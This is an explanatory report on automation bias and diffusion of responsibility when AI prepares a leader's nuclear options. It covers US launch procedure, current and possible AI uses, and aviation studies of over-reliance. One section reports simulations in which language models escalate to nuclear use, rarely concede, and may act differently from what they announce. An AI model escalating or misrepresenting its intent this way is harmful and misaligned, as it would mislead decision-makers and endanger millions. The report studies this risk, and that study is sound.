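# Automation bias and diffusion of responsibility when AI prepares a leader's options in a nuclear crisis

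## How does a leader decide whether to use nuclear weapons?

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy and the other evidence justify. Diffusion of responsibility means that each participant feels less responsible when several people, or people and machines, share a decision. Both are common human failings, and they matter for nuclear policy because a head of state who faces a possible attack has minutes to decide, sees almost none of the evidence first-hand, and chooses from an option menu, the list of actions that other people have prepared. Artificial intelligence (AI) could help prepare or rank that menu. It would then be a decision aid, a system that gives a person information, predictions, options or recommendations but leaves the decision to them.

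Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The public record is fullest for the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the US system includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, all of which support a decision that the president alone makes.

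### Sole authority and the prepared options

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the formal policy to 1948, when the National Security Council left the decision to the president. The principle had large exceptions for decades. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Later presidents withdrew such advance permissions, apparently the last in 1992, because the risk of a catastrophic mistake outweighed the gain in speed.

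US officials prepare the president's nuclear options long before any alarm. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more specific instructions, and planners then pick targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The plans go into the "black book", which travels near the president in a briefcase nicknamed the football. The book was once a heavy set of war plans, but it was simplified after Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it quickly. A former military aide to Bill Clinton compared the simplified version to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear operations, keeps revising the plans as targets appear and disappear.

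A president is not required to choose from the prepared list of strikes. He or she can always do nothing, or ask Strategic Command to draw up a new strike. But former officials told Knight-Boyle that only a strike with few weapons could be ready quickly, since new plans also need legal review. In the shortest crises, a president is therefore limited in practice to the prepared list. Whether the list itself influences the president's choice is a separate question.

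The political scientist Peter Feaver divides nuclear decisions into those where the military wakes up the president and those where the president wakes up the military. In the second kind, a president considers using nuclear weapons before an adversary does, and usually has no deadline. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, similarly writes that a warning of incoming missiles may leave minutes to decide, while other crises may leave days or weeks. The pressure to accept a ready-made answer is greatest when the military wakes up the president.

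### From the first warning to the order

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the system, published the most detailed public timetable in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The table follows his timetable and assumes a Russian missile attack from a great distance.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
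| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
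| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order and transmit launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

People take part in the assessment from the start. Analysts weigh the sensor data against the international situation, so they doubt a sudden alarm more in a calm week than during a war. The rules also call for confirmation from two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Chambers, Warden and two co-authors at the Institute for Defense Analyses describe these checks in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study done for the Pentagon at Congress's request. They add that staff caught every past false missile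 warning before it reached a presidential decision, including those caused by a test scenario loaded into the warning system in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980.

Blair's timetable shows a weakness in this protection. The president's briefing comes at minute 9 or 10, but the radars report between minutes 10 and 15, so a president may be briefed, and begin to lean towards an answer, on satellite evidence alone. Presidents also hear of uncertain threats more often than they used to. According to Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), even the close calls of the Cold War did not reach the president, but other countries' missile launches multiplied over the following decades, and officers notified presidents of ambiguous threats on several occasions.

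The call begins as an emergency conference, in which officials work out what is happening. It becomes a formal decision conference once a launch order looks possible. The secretaries of defence and state, the national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and regional commanders may all take part, but some may not answer in time. Blair reports exercises and real incidents in which none of the key advisers joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Those who join stay silent unless the president asks for their views. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the likely participants had had minimal exposure to the process.

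In the American system, one general has about a minute to describe the threat, set out the options with their expected civilian deaths, and recommend one, which is already a kind of ranking. An AI system that ranked the same options would join or displace an adviser who already has great influence on the decision.

Once the president has chosen, the remaining steps follow a set procedure. The president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The war room then turns the choice into a coded message of about 150 characters. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

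Estimates of how long a leader would have to decide vary. Blair's timetable gives seven minutes. In his earlier article he wrote that the briefing might shrink to 30 seconds and the deliberation to six minutes or less. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate of under ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, gives its volunteers 15 minutes. The estimates probably differ because they start and stop the clock at different points. All of them subtract the time that procedures take from a missile's flight time, and none measures a real decision. Ronald Reagan also wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes "to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

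Missiles from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time Blair's timetable assumes, so a president following that timetable would still be deliberating when they landed.

### Who can refuse?

No official has a veto. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. The defence secretary's role is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) said the secretary might confirm that the order came from the president. Blair denied that the secretary confirms anything, and the more recent edition of the primer omits the sentence.

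Military personnel must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called unexpectedly wanting to use nuclear weapons, he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital interests were at stake, and pressed for more information before anyone went further. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

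These checks are weaker when the military has woken the president with a warning of incoming missiles. The warning alone answers Kehler's first questions, and lawyers have already cleared the options in the book. In a discussion reported in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, one participant doubted that fresh legal advice would reach the president in time. Refusal further down the chain of command does little. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, so three crews could refuse without stopping the launch. Blair adds that the order goes straight from the Pentagon to the crews, and that a general who tried to cancel it would almost certainly be too late.

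In practice, then, the check on a bad recommendation during an attack warning is the president's own judgement, plus whatever the people on the call volunteer.

### Launch under attack

A president may have little time to decide because of one option, launch under attack, which means launching nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike but before it destroys them. Submarines on patrol can hide and bombers can take off, but missiles in silos cannot move. A president who wants to use the silo-based missiles before a large attack arrives must therefore decide while the incoming weapons are still in flight.

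The president does not have to launch under attack, meaning before the enemy's missiles land. Chambers and colleagues note that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on this option. The United States would still have its submarines after an attack, and after a small attack it would also have hundreds of land-based missiles. They see strong pressure for a prompt launch only if an enemy attempted a massive disarming strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. A president may "ride out" the strike and respond later, when the country would have suffered catastrophic damage but the president would have far better information.

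Chambers and colleagues also reject the idea, suggested by timetables like Blair's, that an alarm leads directly to a launch. In their account, officials move back and forth between assessing the situation and developing a response, and an order to use nuclear weapons is one possible result, with no presumption in its favour. They defend the ability to launch promptly because it makes an enemy less sure of success. They warn that hesitating for lack of time can also be a mistake, because the president might then fail to prevent further nuclear strikes.

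Former insiders describe stronger pressure to launch. General Lee Butler, who once headed the strategic forces, said that operators never accepted absorbing a first wave and instead built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The slang for this is "jamming" the president, and Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still featured it. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues reported that the scripts for these conferences had become more conversational and that training focused less on a massive attack.

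Both descriptions may be accurate, since one concerns what policy permits and the other concerns what the staff following checklists expect. No president has had to make this decision under a real attack, so the strength of the pressure to strike is unknown. That pressure matters a good deal when AI prepares the options, because a ranked list of strikes would reach a president who may already feel pushed to choose one.

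### How other nuclear states differ

Other governments disclose much less. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, practically every nuclear-armed state appears to concentrate the authority in a single leader. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, see a tension in all such arrangements between preventing an unauthorised launch and ensuring that the leader can always launch. In Russia the president decides, but the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases too, and outsiders disagree about whether an order needs their participation. China has published little about its procedure. Analysts generally assume that the top Communist Party leadership would decide through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and China officially pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. Britain's prime minister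 authorises use and also leaves a sealed letter aboard each missile submarine in case an attack destroys the government. In France the president decides. Neither Britain nor France has missiles in silos, so neither faces the American pressure to fire them before they are lost. India's stated doctrine gives the decision to a Political Council under the prime minister, while Pakistan has a National Command Authority in which ministers sit with military chiefs. It is uncertain how either body would work in a fast crisis.

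### The psychological terms

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver follows the satnav into a closed road despite a sign saying it is closed. An omission error is failing to act because the automated system gave no prompt, as when a driver feels the car pulling to one side but ignores it because no warning light has come on. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, expects over-trust in machines to worsen under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, all of which a nuclear alert would bring.

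Automation bias means giving an automated aid more weight than its record and the other evidence justify. If an aid is right 19 times in 20 and the user has nothing else to go on, following it is sensible, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice that is good enough to accept. For example, a traveller whom a satnav once misled might go back to guessing the route and arrive late every week.

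People use the word "responsibility" for several things. Sense of agency is the experience of causing one's own action and its effects, as when someone flicks a switch, sees the lamp come on at once and feels that they lit the room. Felt responsibility is how far a person regards an outcome as theirs to answer for. A host whose guest falls ill after dinner may feel responsible even though the guest blames nobody. Accountability is being required to justify a decision to others who can blame or punish, as a shop manager must explain a day's missing takings to the owner. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each person leaves a task to the others, for example when everyone in a shared flat sees the overflowing bin and nobody empties it.

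A president can feel less responsible for a decision while remaining just as accountable to Congress, voters and the courts. A rule that a human must give the order establishes who is publicly accountable for it, but does not determine how responsible that person feels.

### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. Satellites detect missiles rising from an adversary's territory, and the warning teams report high confidence in an attack. When the president joins the call, twelve minutes remain to choose a response if the country's own land-based missiles are to launch in time. On Blair's timetable, the president would join between the fifth and sixth minutes after the adversary's launch, before any radar has confirmed the attack.

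A decision aid displays three strike options. Option A hits the adversary's remaining missile fields, with an estimated 300,000 deaths. Option B adds bomber and submarine bases, with an estimated two million deaths. Option C adds command centres in and around cities, with an estimated nine million deaths. The aid ranks B first, A second and C third. It does not explain this ranking or list waiting as an option. The head of Strategic Command is on the line, and the defence secretary may join. The president can ask questions, choose any option, or choose none.

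A president could plausibly use a screen to follow an attack. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force was leading work on a decision-support tool for presidents and their advisers, because voice and video calls alone gave a poor picture of a complicated attack. They said the tool was meant to improve awareness of the situation, and did not say it would rank strikes.

People often confuse the claim that a president may accept wrong advice with the claim that the president may feel less responsible for the decision. Suppose that in this case the casualty estimate for option B is far too low, and the head of Strategic Command says it looks odd. A president who orders B anyway because the machine put it first has made a commission error, but may still feel wholly responsible for every death that follows.

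The other claim is that the president may feel less responsible for accepting advice, even when the advice is good and the president judges it well. Suppose the estimates are sound and B really is the least bad strike. The president questions the general, thinks it through and orders B, but still feels that the planners and the machine made the decision and that the president only announced it.

The first memorandum Harry Truman read on the atomic bomb treated its use, and Japan as the target, as settled. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive to bomb, and the documents that Knight-Boyle reviews indicate that Truman did not initiate it. In his memoirs he nevertheless claimed the final decision for himself and added, "Let there be no mistake about it". The memoirs are weak evidence of how responsible he felt in 1945, but they show that a leader can claim full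 responsibility for a choice that others had largely made for him.

Testing for automation bias requires comparing people's decisions with and without a faulty aid, while testing for diffusion of responsibility requires measuring how responsible people feel for outcomes, whether or not they chose well. The remedies may differ too. A more accurate machine would give the president less bad advice to accept, but it might also make it easier for the president to treat the machine as responsible for the decision. The two effects could reinforce each other if a leader who feels less answerable also checks the advice less carefully, but that would need separate evidence.

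## What part could AI play in preparing the options?

The decision aid in the invented case ranked three strikes. Before a leader gives an order, AI could also combine the warning data, predict how the adversary would respond, generate the options and draft the briefing. "AI" here covers programs that follow rules people wrote, programs that learn patterns from data, and language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce new text.

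The risk of using AI depends on the task. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), 30 nuclear and AI specialists at a February 2025 workshop rated planning, targeting and decision support as riskier than maintenance or early warning. They were less worried about AI output that people have time to check.

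| Task | What the leader would see | What the leader would not see |
|---|---|---|
| Combining warning data | A statement such as "high confidence" in an attack | The signals the software discarded and the weight it gave each sensor |
| Predicting the adversary's response | A forecast, perhaps with a probability | The past cases behind the forecast and how well they fit this crisis |
| Generating options | A short list of actions | Actions the software rejected or never considered |
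| Ranking options | An order, or a single recommendation | The value the software put on deaths, military damage and delay |
| Drafting the briefing | A page of text or a minute of speech | Doubts and disagreements that the summary left out |

### What each task involves

Warning systems produce more satellite and radar data than people can easily sort in a crisis. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software judges whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or spot readings that suggest a broken sensor. If such software works, it stops false alarms before they reach the president, but it could also wrongly discard a real missile without the president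 hearing about it. Agahi adds that detecting a launch is easier than knowing whether it is an attack, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

Predicting an adversary's behaviour is harder, because there have been few nuclear crises to learn from. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. Its product reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 right, or 78%. The figure appears to come from the company, and it means little unless we know what the product predicted. A program that forecast "no missile launch" every day would almost always be right, but it could never warn of a launch.

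During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN that was meant to warn its leaders of a surprise American nuclear attack. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, says that officials often fed it biased data and that its output increased the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first.

Human planners currently write the option menu. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, suggests that AI could revise it during a war. It might flag some targets as irrelevant to the president's political aim or as destroyed by earlier strikes. The president would then see a shorter, more current list, but would not see the damage reports behind it or know whether they were right.

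In the invented case, a ranking could hide a judgment about how much weight to give deaths. Suppose the aid scores each strike by the percentage of the adversary's remaining nuclear weapons it would destroy, minus five points for every million deaths. If option A destroys 50%, B 70% and C 75%, they score 48.5, 60 and 30, so B comes first. With a penalty of 15 points per million, A scores 45.5 and B scores 40, so A comes first. Somebody chose the penalty, perhaps years earlier, and the president sees only the resulting order. A language model might rank the strikes without any explicit penalty that an official could inspect.

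The head of Strategic Command may have only a minute to speak, so the draft of the briefing determines what the president hears. An analyst might write that option B would kill two million people and that the true figure could be three times higher. A summary that included the estimate but left out the uncertainty would mislead the president, even though what it said was accurate.

### How the machine's part gets lost

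A president could receive machine output without looking at a screen. Suppose a program estimates how many people one option would kill. A planner finds the number plausible and copies it into the options file, a senior officer puts it in a summary, and the head of Strategic Command reads it out over the phone. Everyone has done their job, but the president hears the number as a general's estimate. If the president asks "How sure are you?", the general can describe only their confidence in the staff, and may not know that a program produced the number. A later section discusses whether the people in between would catch a mistake.

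AI already helps prepare options in ordinary military planning. General Randall Reed heads Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment. He told DefenseScoop that his staff use AI to generate options faster and earlier for Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, so that Correll can develop his own options sooner. The interview was republished in Spanish as Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*. Reed was talking about logistics and the movement of forces, and he did not suggest that AI generates nuclear strike options. But Correll, who would brief the president during an attack warning, already receives some options that AI helped generate.

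Output can also move between systems. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop pointed out that nuclear and conventional forces share parts of their command networks, so people could use an analysis for a purpose its designers never intended.

### What the United States already uses

The best-documented use is in early warning. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2025 that the United States uses older, rule-based AI to combine data from several command centres. It said the government was probably also exploring machine learning, but that it was unclear whether language models were being considered. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They mentioned work on protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack, but said the Pentagon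 was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

Correll told DefenseScoop that AI was helping his staff make decisions faster than adversaries could. Strategic Command also supplies surveillance and intelligence to other commands, so his remark may not have been about nuclear decisions. None of these accounts describes AI generating or ranking nuclear options for a president.

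The military has gone much further with conventional weapons. According to Agahi, American forces used AI during the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the work. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* names the tools as Claude and Maven, a Pentagon system for analysing intelligence. It also cites military sources who told the *Washington Post* that AI had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations".

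Agahi links the war to the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, citing a strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February that killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The use of AI in the campaign alone does not prove that AI selected the school or that an officer trusted it too much. The war does show that the American military will let language models help prepare strikes when it wants to move faster.

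### Plans and speculation

The Pentagon is replacing much of its nuclear command system. In the summer of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, Correll told a conference that the Pentagon was doing this while also replacing missiles, submarines and bombers and integrating AI. In the reported remarks, he did not say which nuclear tasks AI would do. Agahi reports a more specific plan, in which the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts might miss.

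The Federation of American Scientists' workshop found in 2025 that much of the existing system was too old to run modern AI, and that the United States had no agreed guidance for deciding which uses to allow. Governments have pledged to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but participants saw no shared understanding of what the pledges require in practice.

Other uses are still speculation. Vaddi imagines an advanced AI model inside the command system that combines intelligence faster and perhaps more accurately than people. He also imagines a president, decades from now, approving "option 1A," after which autonomous weapons attack its targets without a separate approval for each. *The New Republic* infers from contracts and officials' statements that the AI used against Iran is coming to the nuclear arsenal, where it would help predict launches and support attacks on missiles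 before they leave the ground. The contracts are evidence of interest in prediction, but not proof that such a system is in use.

Much less is known about Russia and China. Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, but it was designed to ensure retaliation if the leadership died, not to advise a living leader. Johnson's account, written several years ago, described tight central control in China, with warheads stored apart from their missiles. He argued that authoritarian leaders who fear a coup might have a motive to automate, because fewer officials would need to be involved. As Vaddi says, governments keep the details of how their militaries use AI secret.

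### Payne's simulation of nuclear crises

Because so little is known about real systems, researchers have tested how commercial language models behave in invented crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The fictional states loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers, and the seven scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to the regime's survival.

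On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number, from -95 to 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions.

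The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained "territory", a measure of overall advantage, and a five-point lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

Payne counted how often each model reached four levels. Signalling meant steps short of an attack, such as putting nuclear weapons on alert or carrying out a test explosion. Tactical use began with a limited nuclear strike on a military target. A strategic threat meant threatening the enemy's cities, and strategic war meant attacking them. Each percentage below is a share of a model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

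| Model | Signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic war, once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning before a strategic strike in one case and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other, but the simulation raised both to all-out war.

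News reports often confused nuclear signalling with nuclear strikes, partly because the same percentage appears twice in Payne's paper. Both sides signalled in 95% of games, and 95% of games also reached the level Payne calls tactical use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* used the figure for tactical strikes, while Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) used it for signalling. Computer Weekly used it for both and attributed Gemini's tactical rate to GPT-5.2.

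The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat below the 95% reported for tactical use, though it would still be very high. Payne's category of tactical use includes every action above a limited strike, and two of those actions are threats. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities therefore counted as having reached tactical use, although it had not used a nuclear weapon. Payne reports three strategic threats made before either side had used one.

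The models rarely backed down. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most conciliatory action they chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. They did reduce the level of violence 25% of the time after an opponent's nuclear-level action, and 18% of the time after tactical nuclear use or higher. Axios's *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applied the 25% figure to cases in which an enemy had used nuclear weapons, but that figure includes responses to mere signals.

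### What deadlines did

Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and nine had only a general limit of 40. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached tactical use every time and won six of eight games. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning). Claude's highest actions barely changed, but it won all six games against other models without a deadline and two of six with one.

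GPT-5.2 was behind in the last turn of one game. It wrote in its reasoning that it had no more turns to recover and that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won the game.

This change looks worrying because a president must decide within minutes, though the deadline may not have caused all of it. Payne used different scenarios for the two groups and acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. He told the models in one deadline scenario that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action, so a model that struck first in that scenario was partly following its recommendation.

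The scoring also favoured escalation. The more aggressive side usually gained territory, and threats against cities received their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers, but they saw the results of earlier turns. The percentages therefore describe how three models played this game, not how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president.

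*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) also found that several earlier models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario affected the models considerably. The same paper points out that Payne ran all his games in English, so his results may not hold for other languages.

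### What games between models leave out

The models in Payne's games played leaders who were trying to win, and did not advise anyone. A model asked to set out three options and their drawbacks might behave differently. No people played the same game, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. Payne also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that newer models may behave differently.

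The games also cannot measure automation bias, since no human was there to accept or reject a model's advice. A careful model that leaders never questioned could be more dangerous than a much more aggressive one that they ignored. Payne's results do suggest that testing a model in a calm, open-ended scenario may be a poor guide to the advice it would give under a deadline.

### The case for using AI

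Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, told ChinaTalk that keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether would be "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to bring large benefits in detecting attacks, but wants the president to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi similarly argues that if software combined the intelligence a few minutes faster than people can, the president would have those minutes to think and might be more willing to wait.

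AI could shorten the analysis but not the wait for a second source, because ground radars can't detect the missiles until they come into view. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop also feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions, which would use up the time saved. The organisation recommends first checking whether a change in nuclear policy or a simpler technical upgrade could give leaders more time at less risk.

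AI could also catch human and mechanical mistakes. A program that recognises faulty equipment might have flagged the failed computer chip behind the false alarm of 1980 before people had to work out the cause. Officials at Rhombus Power say the company used its AI to identify activity at Pakistani bases, during a flare-up with India, that observers could have mistaken for preparations to use nuclear weapons. If that is true, the AI made war less likely, but the claim comes from the company that sells it.

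An AI aid might also find ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. If its reported position is out of date, planners may assign two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. With better tracking, a conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy it, and planners could drop the nuclear option. This would spare many lives if war had already begun. Before a war, though, even a conventional attack on an adversary's nuclear launchers could provoke the nuclear exchange it was meant to prevent.

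Finally, AI could spell out the likely consequences of each option. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that it could help officials "understand escalation pathways", though he does not want a computer to make the decision. An aid might show that one option could lead the adversary to attack an ally, and what choices the president would then have. Payne likewise sees simulations as a way to explore thousands of possible crises, provided that researchers first establish where models reason like people. Planners could do this work in peacetime, when they have days to question a forecast and can change the option menu before a president needs it. The forecast would be much harder to check in the few minutes after an attack warning.

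## When do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

Much of the early research on automation bias comes from aviation, where computers had taken over a lot of the work of monitoring aircraft. Mistakes in aviation are also easy for experimenters to identify. If a computer reports an engine fire while every other instrument shows a healthy engine, a pilot who shuts the engine down has made a commission error.

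### The false engine fire

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, flown by pilots of computerised aircraft. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known test. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could help confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the warning system falsely indicated a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

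The pilots shut down the engine even though they knew not to do so on the basis of the message alone. They wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running, even though shutting it down might look like the cautious response.

Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see, even though those signs had been absent. An adviser who sincerely says they checked a warning could be making the same mistake.

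### Students with and without an aid

The pilot study could not show how people would have performed without the automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students working with and without automation in a simple flight simulation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the method and results.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a decision aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

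Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The table gives the average number of correct responses. The unaided figure for wrong instructions is calculated from the other averages.

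| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall, although the abstract of the 1999 paper gives the opposite result. The students without it did better only on the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it was wrong. If the students had behaved the same way with an aid that was wrong about one time in five, it would have given them no overall benefit.

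This calculation gives every event equal weight, but in a nuclear crisis one wrong instruction could do more harm than thousands of correct ones could prevent. An aid that improves average performance might therefore still be too dangerous to use.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so thinking too highly of it does not explain these mistakes. It announced 94% of events and its instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students' average estimate for both figures was about 82%. Many of them still followed it when a glance at the gauges would have shown that it was wrong.

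### Why people miss the mistake

Alberdi (2009) warns that calling all such errors "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy, because the errors have several causes. For example, training people to check more often will not help those who already check but fail to notice what they see.

The simplest explanation is that people check less when they have an aid. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with engineering students who supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an aid diagnosed the fault. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings, so the researchers could see which readings each student had looked at.

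In one experiment, 88 students used an automated diagnostic aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 accepted that diagnosis. Six of the 11 had not opened all the readings they needed to spot the mistake, but the other five had.

The researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five participants could not answer correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The four had looked at the readings but had not taken them in.

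An earlier experiment by the same team had a similar result. Of 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted its first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading once the readings conflicted with the diagnosis, while those who missed it did not slow down.

A busy person might also stop checking because other work needs their attention. The students in the life-support simulation had extra tasks, and Skitka's students had to steer with a joystick while watching the gauges. But Skitka found no significant improvement in joystick control among students with the aid, so there is little sign that they used the attention they saved on the gauges to steer better.

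Another possible cause is discounting, or noticing contrary evidence but giving it too little weight. Only one of the 11 students in the life-support experiment clearly did this. He could report the contradictory readings but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway.

Skitka tested directly whether people discount evidence that contradicts a computer. Participants read about emergencies in which a computer and some gauges disagreed, and were told how reliable each source was. In one scenario, 70 students had to decide which of two aircraft engines to shut down. They usually followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Participants also showed no overall preference in scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant. People seem able to use contrary evidence when it is in front of them and they know how good it is. However, these were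 written scenarios, so participants were not flying an aircraft or facing a real emergency.

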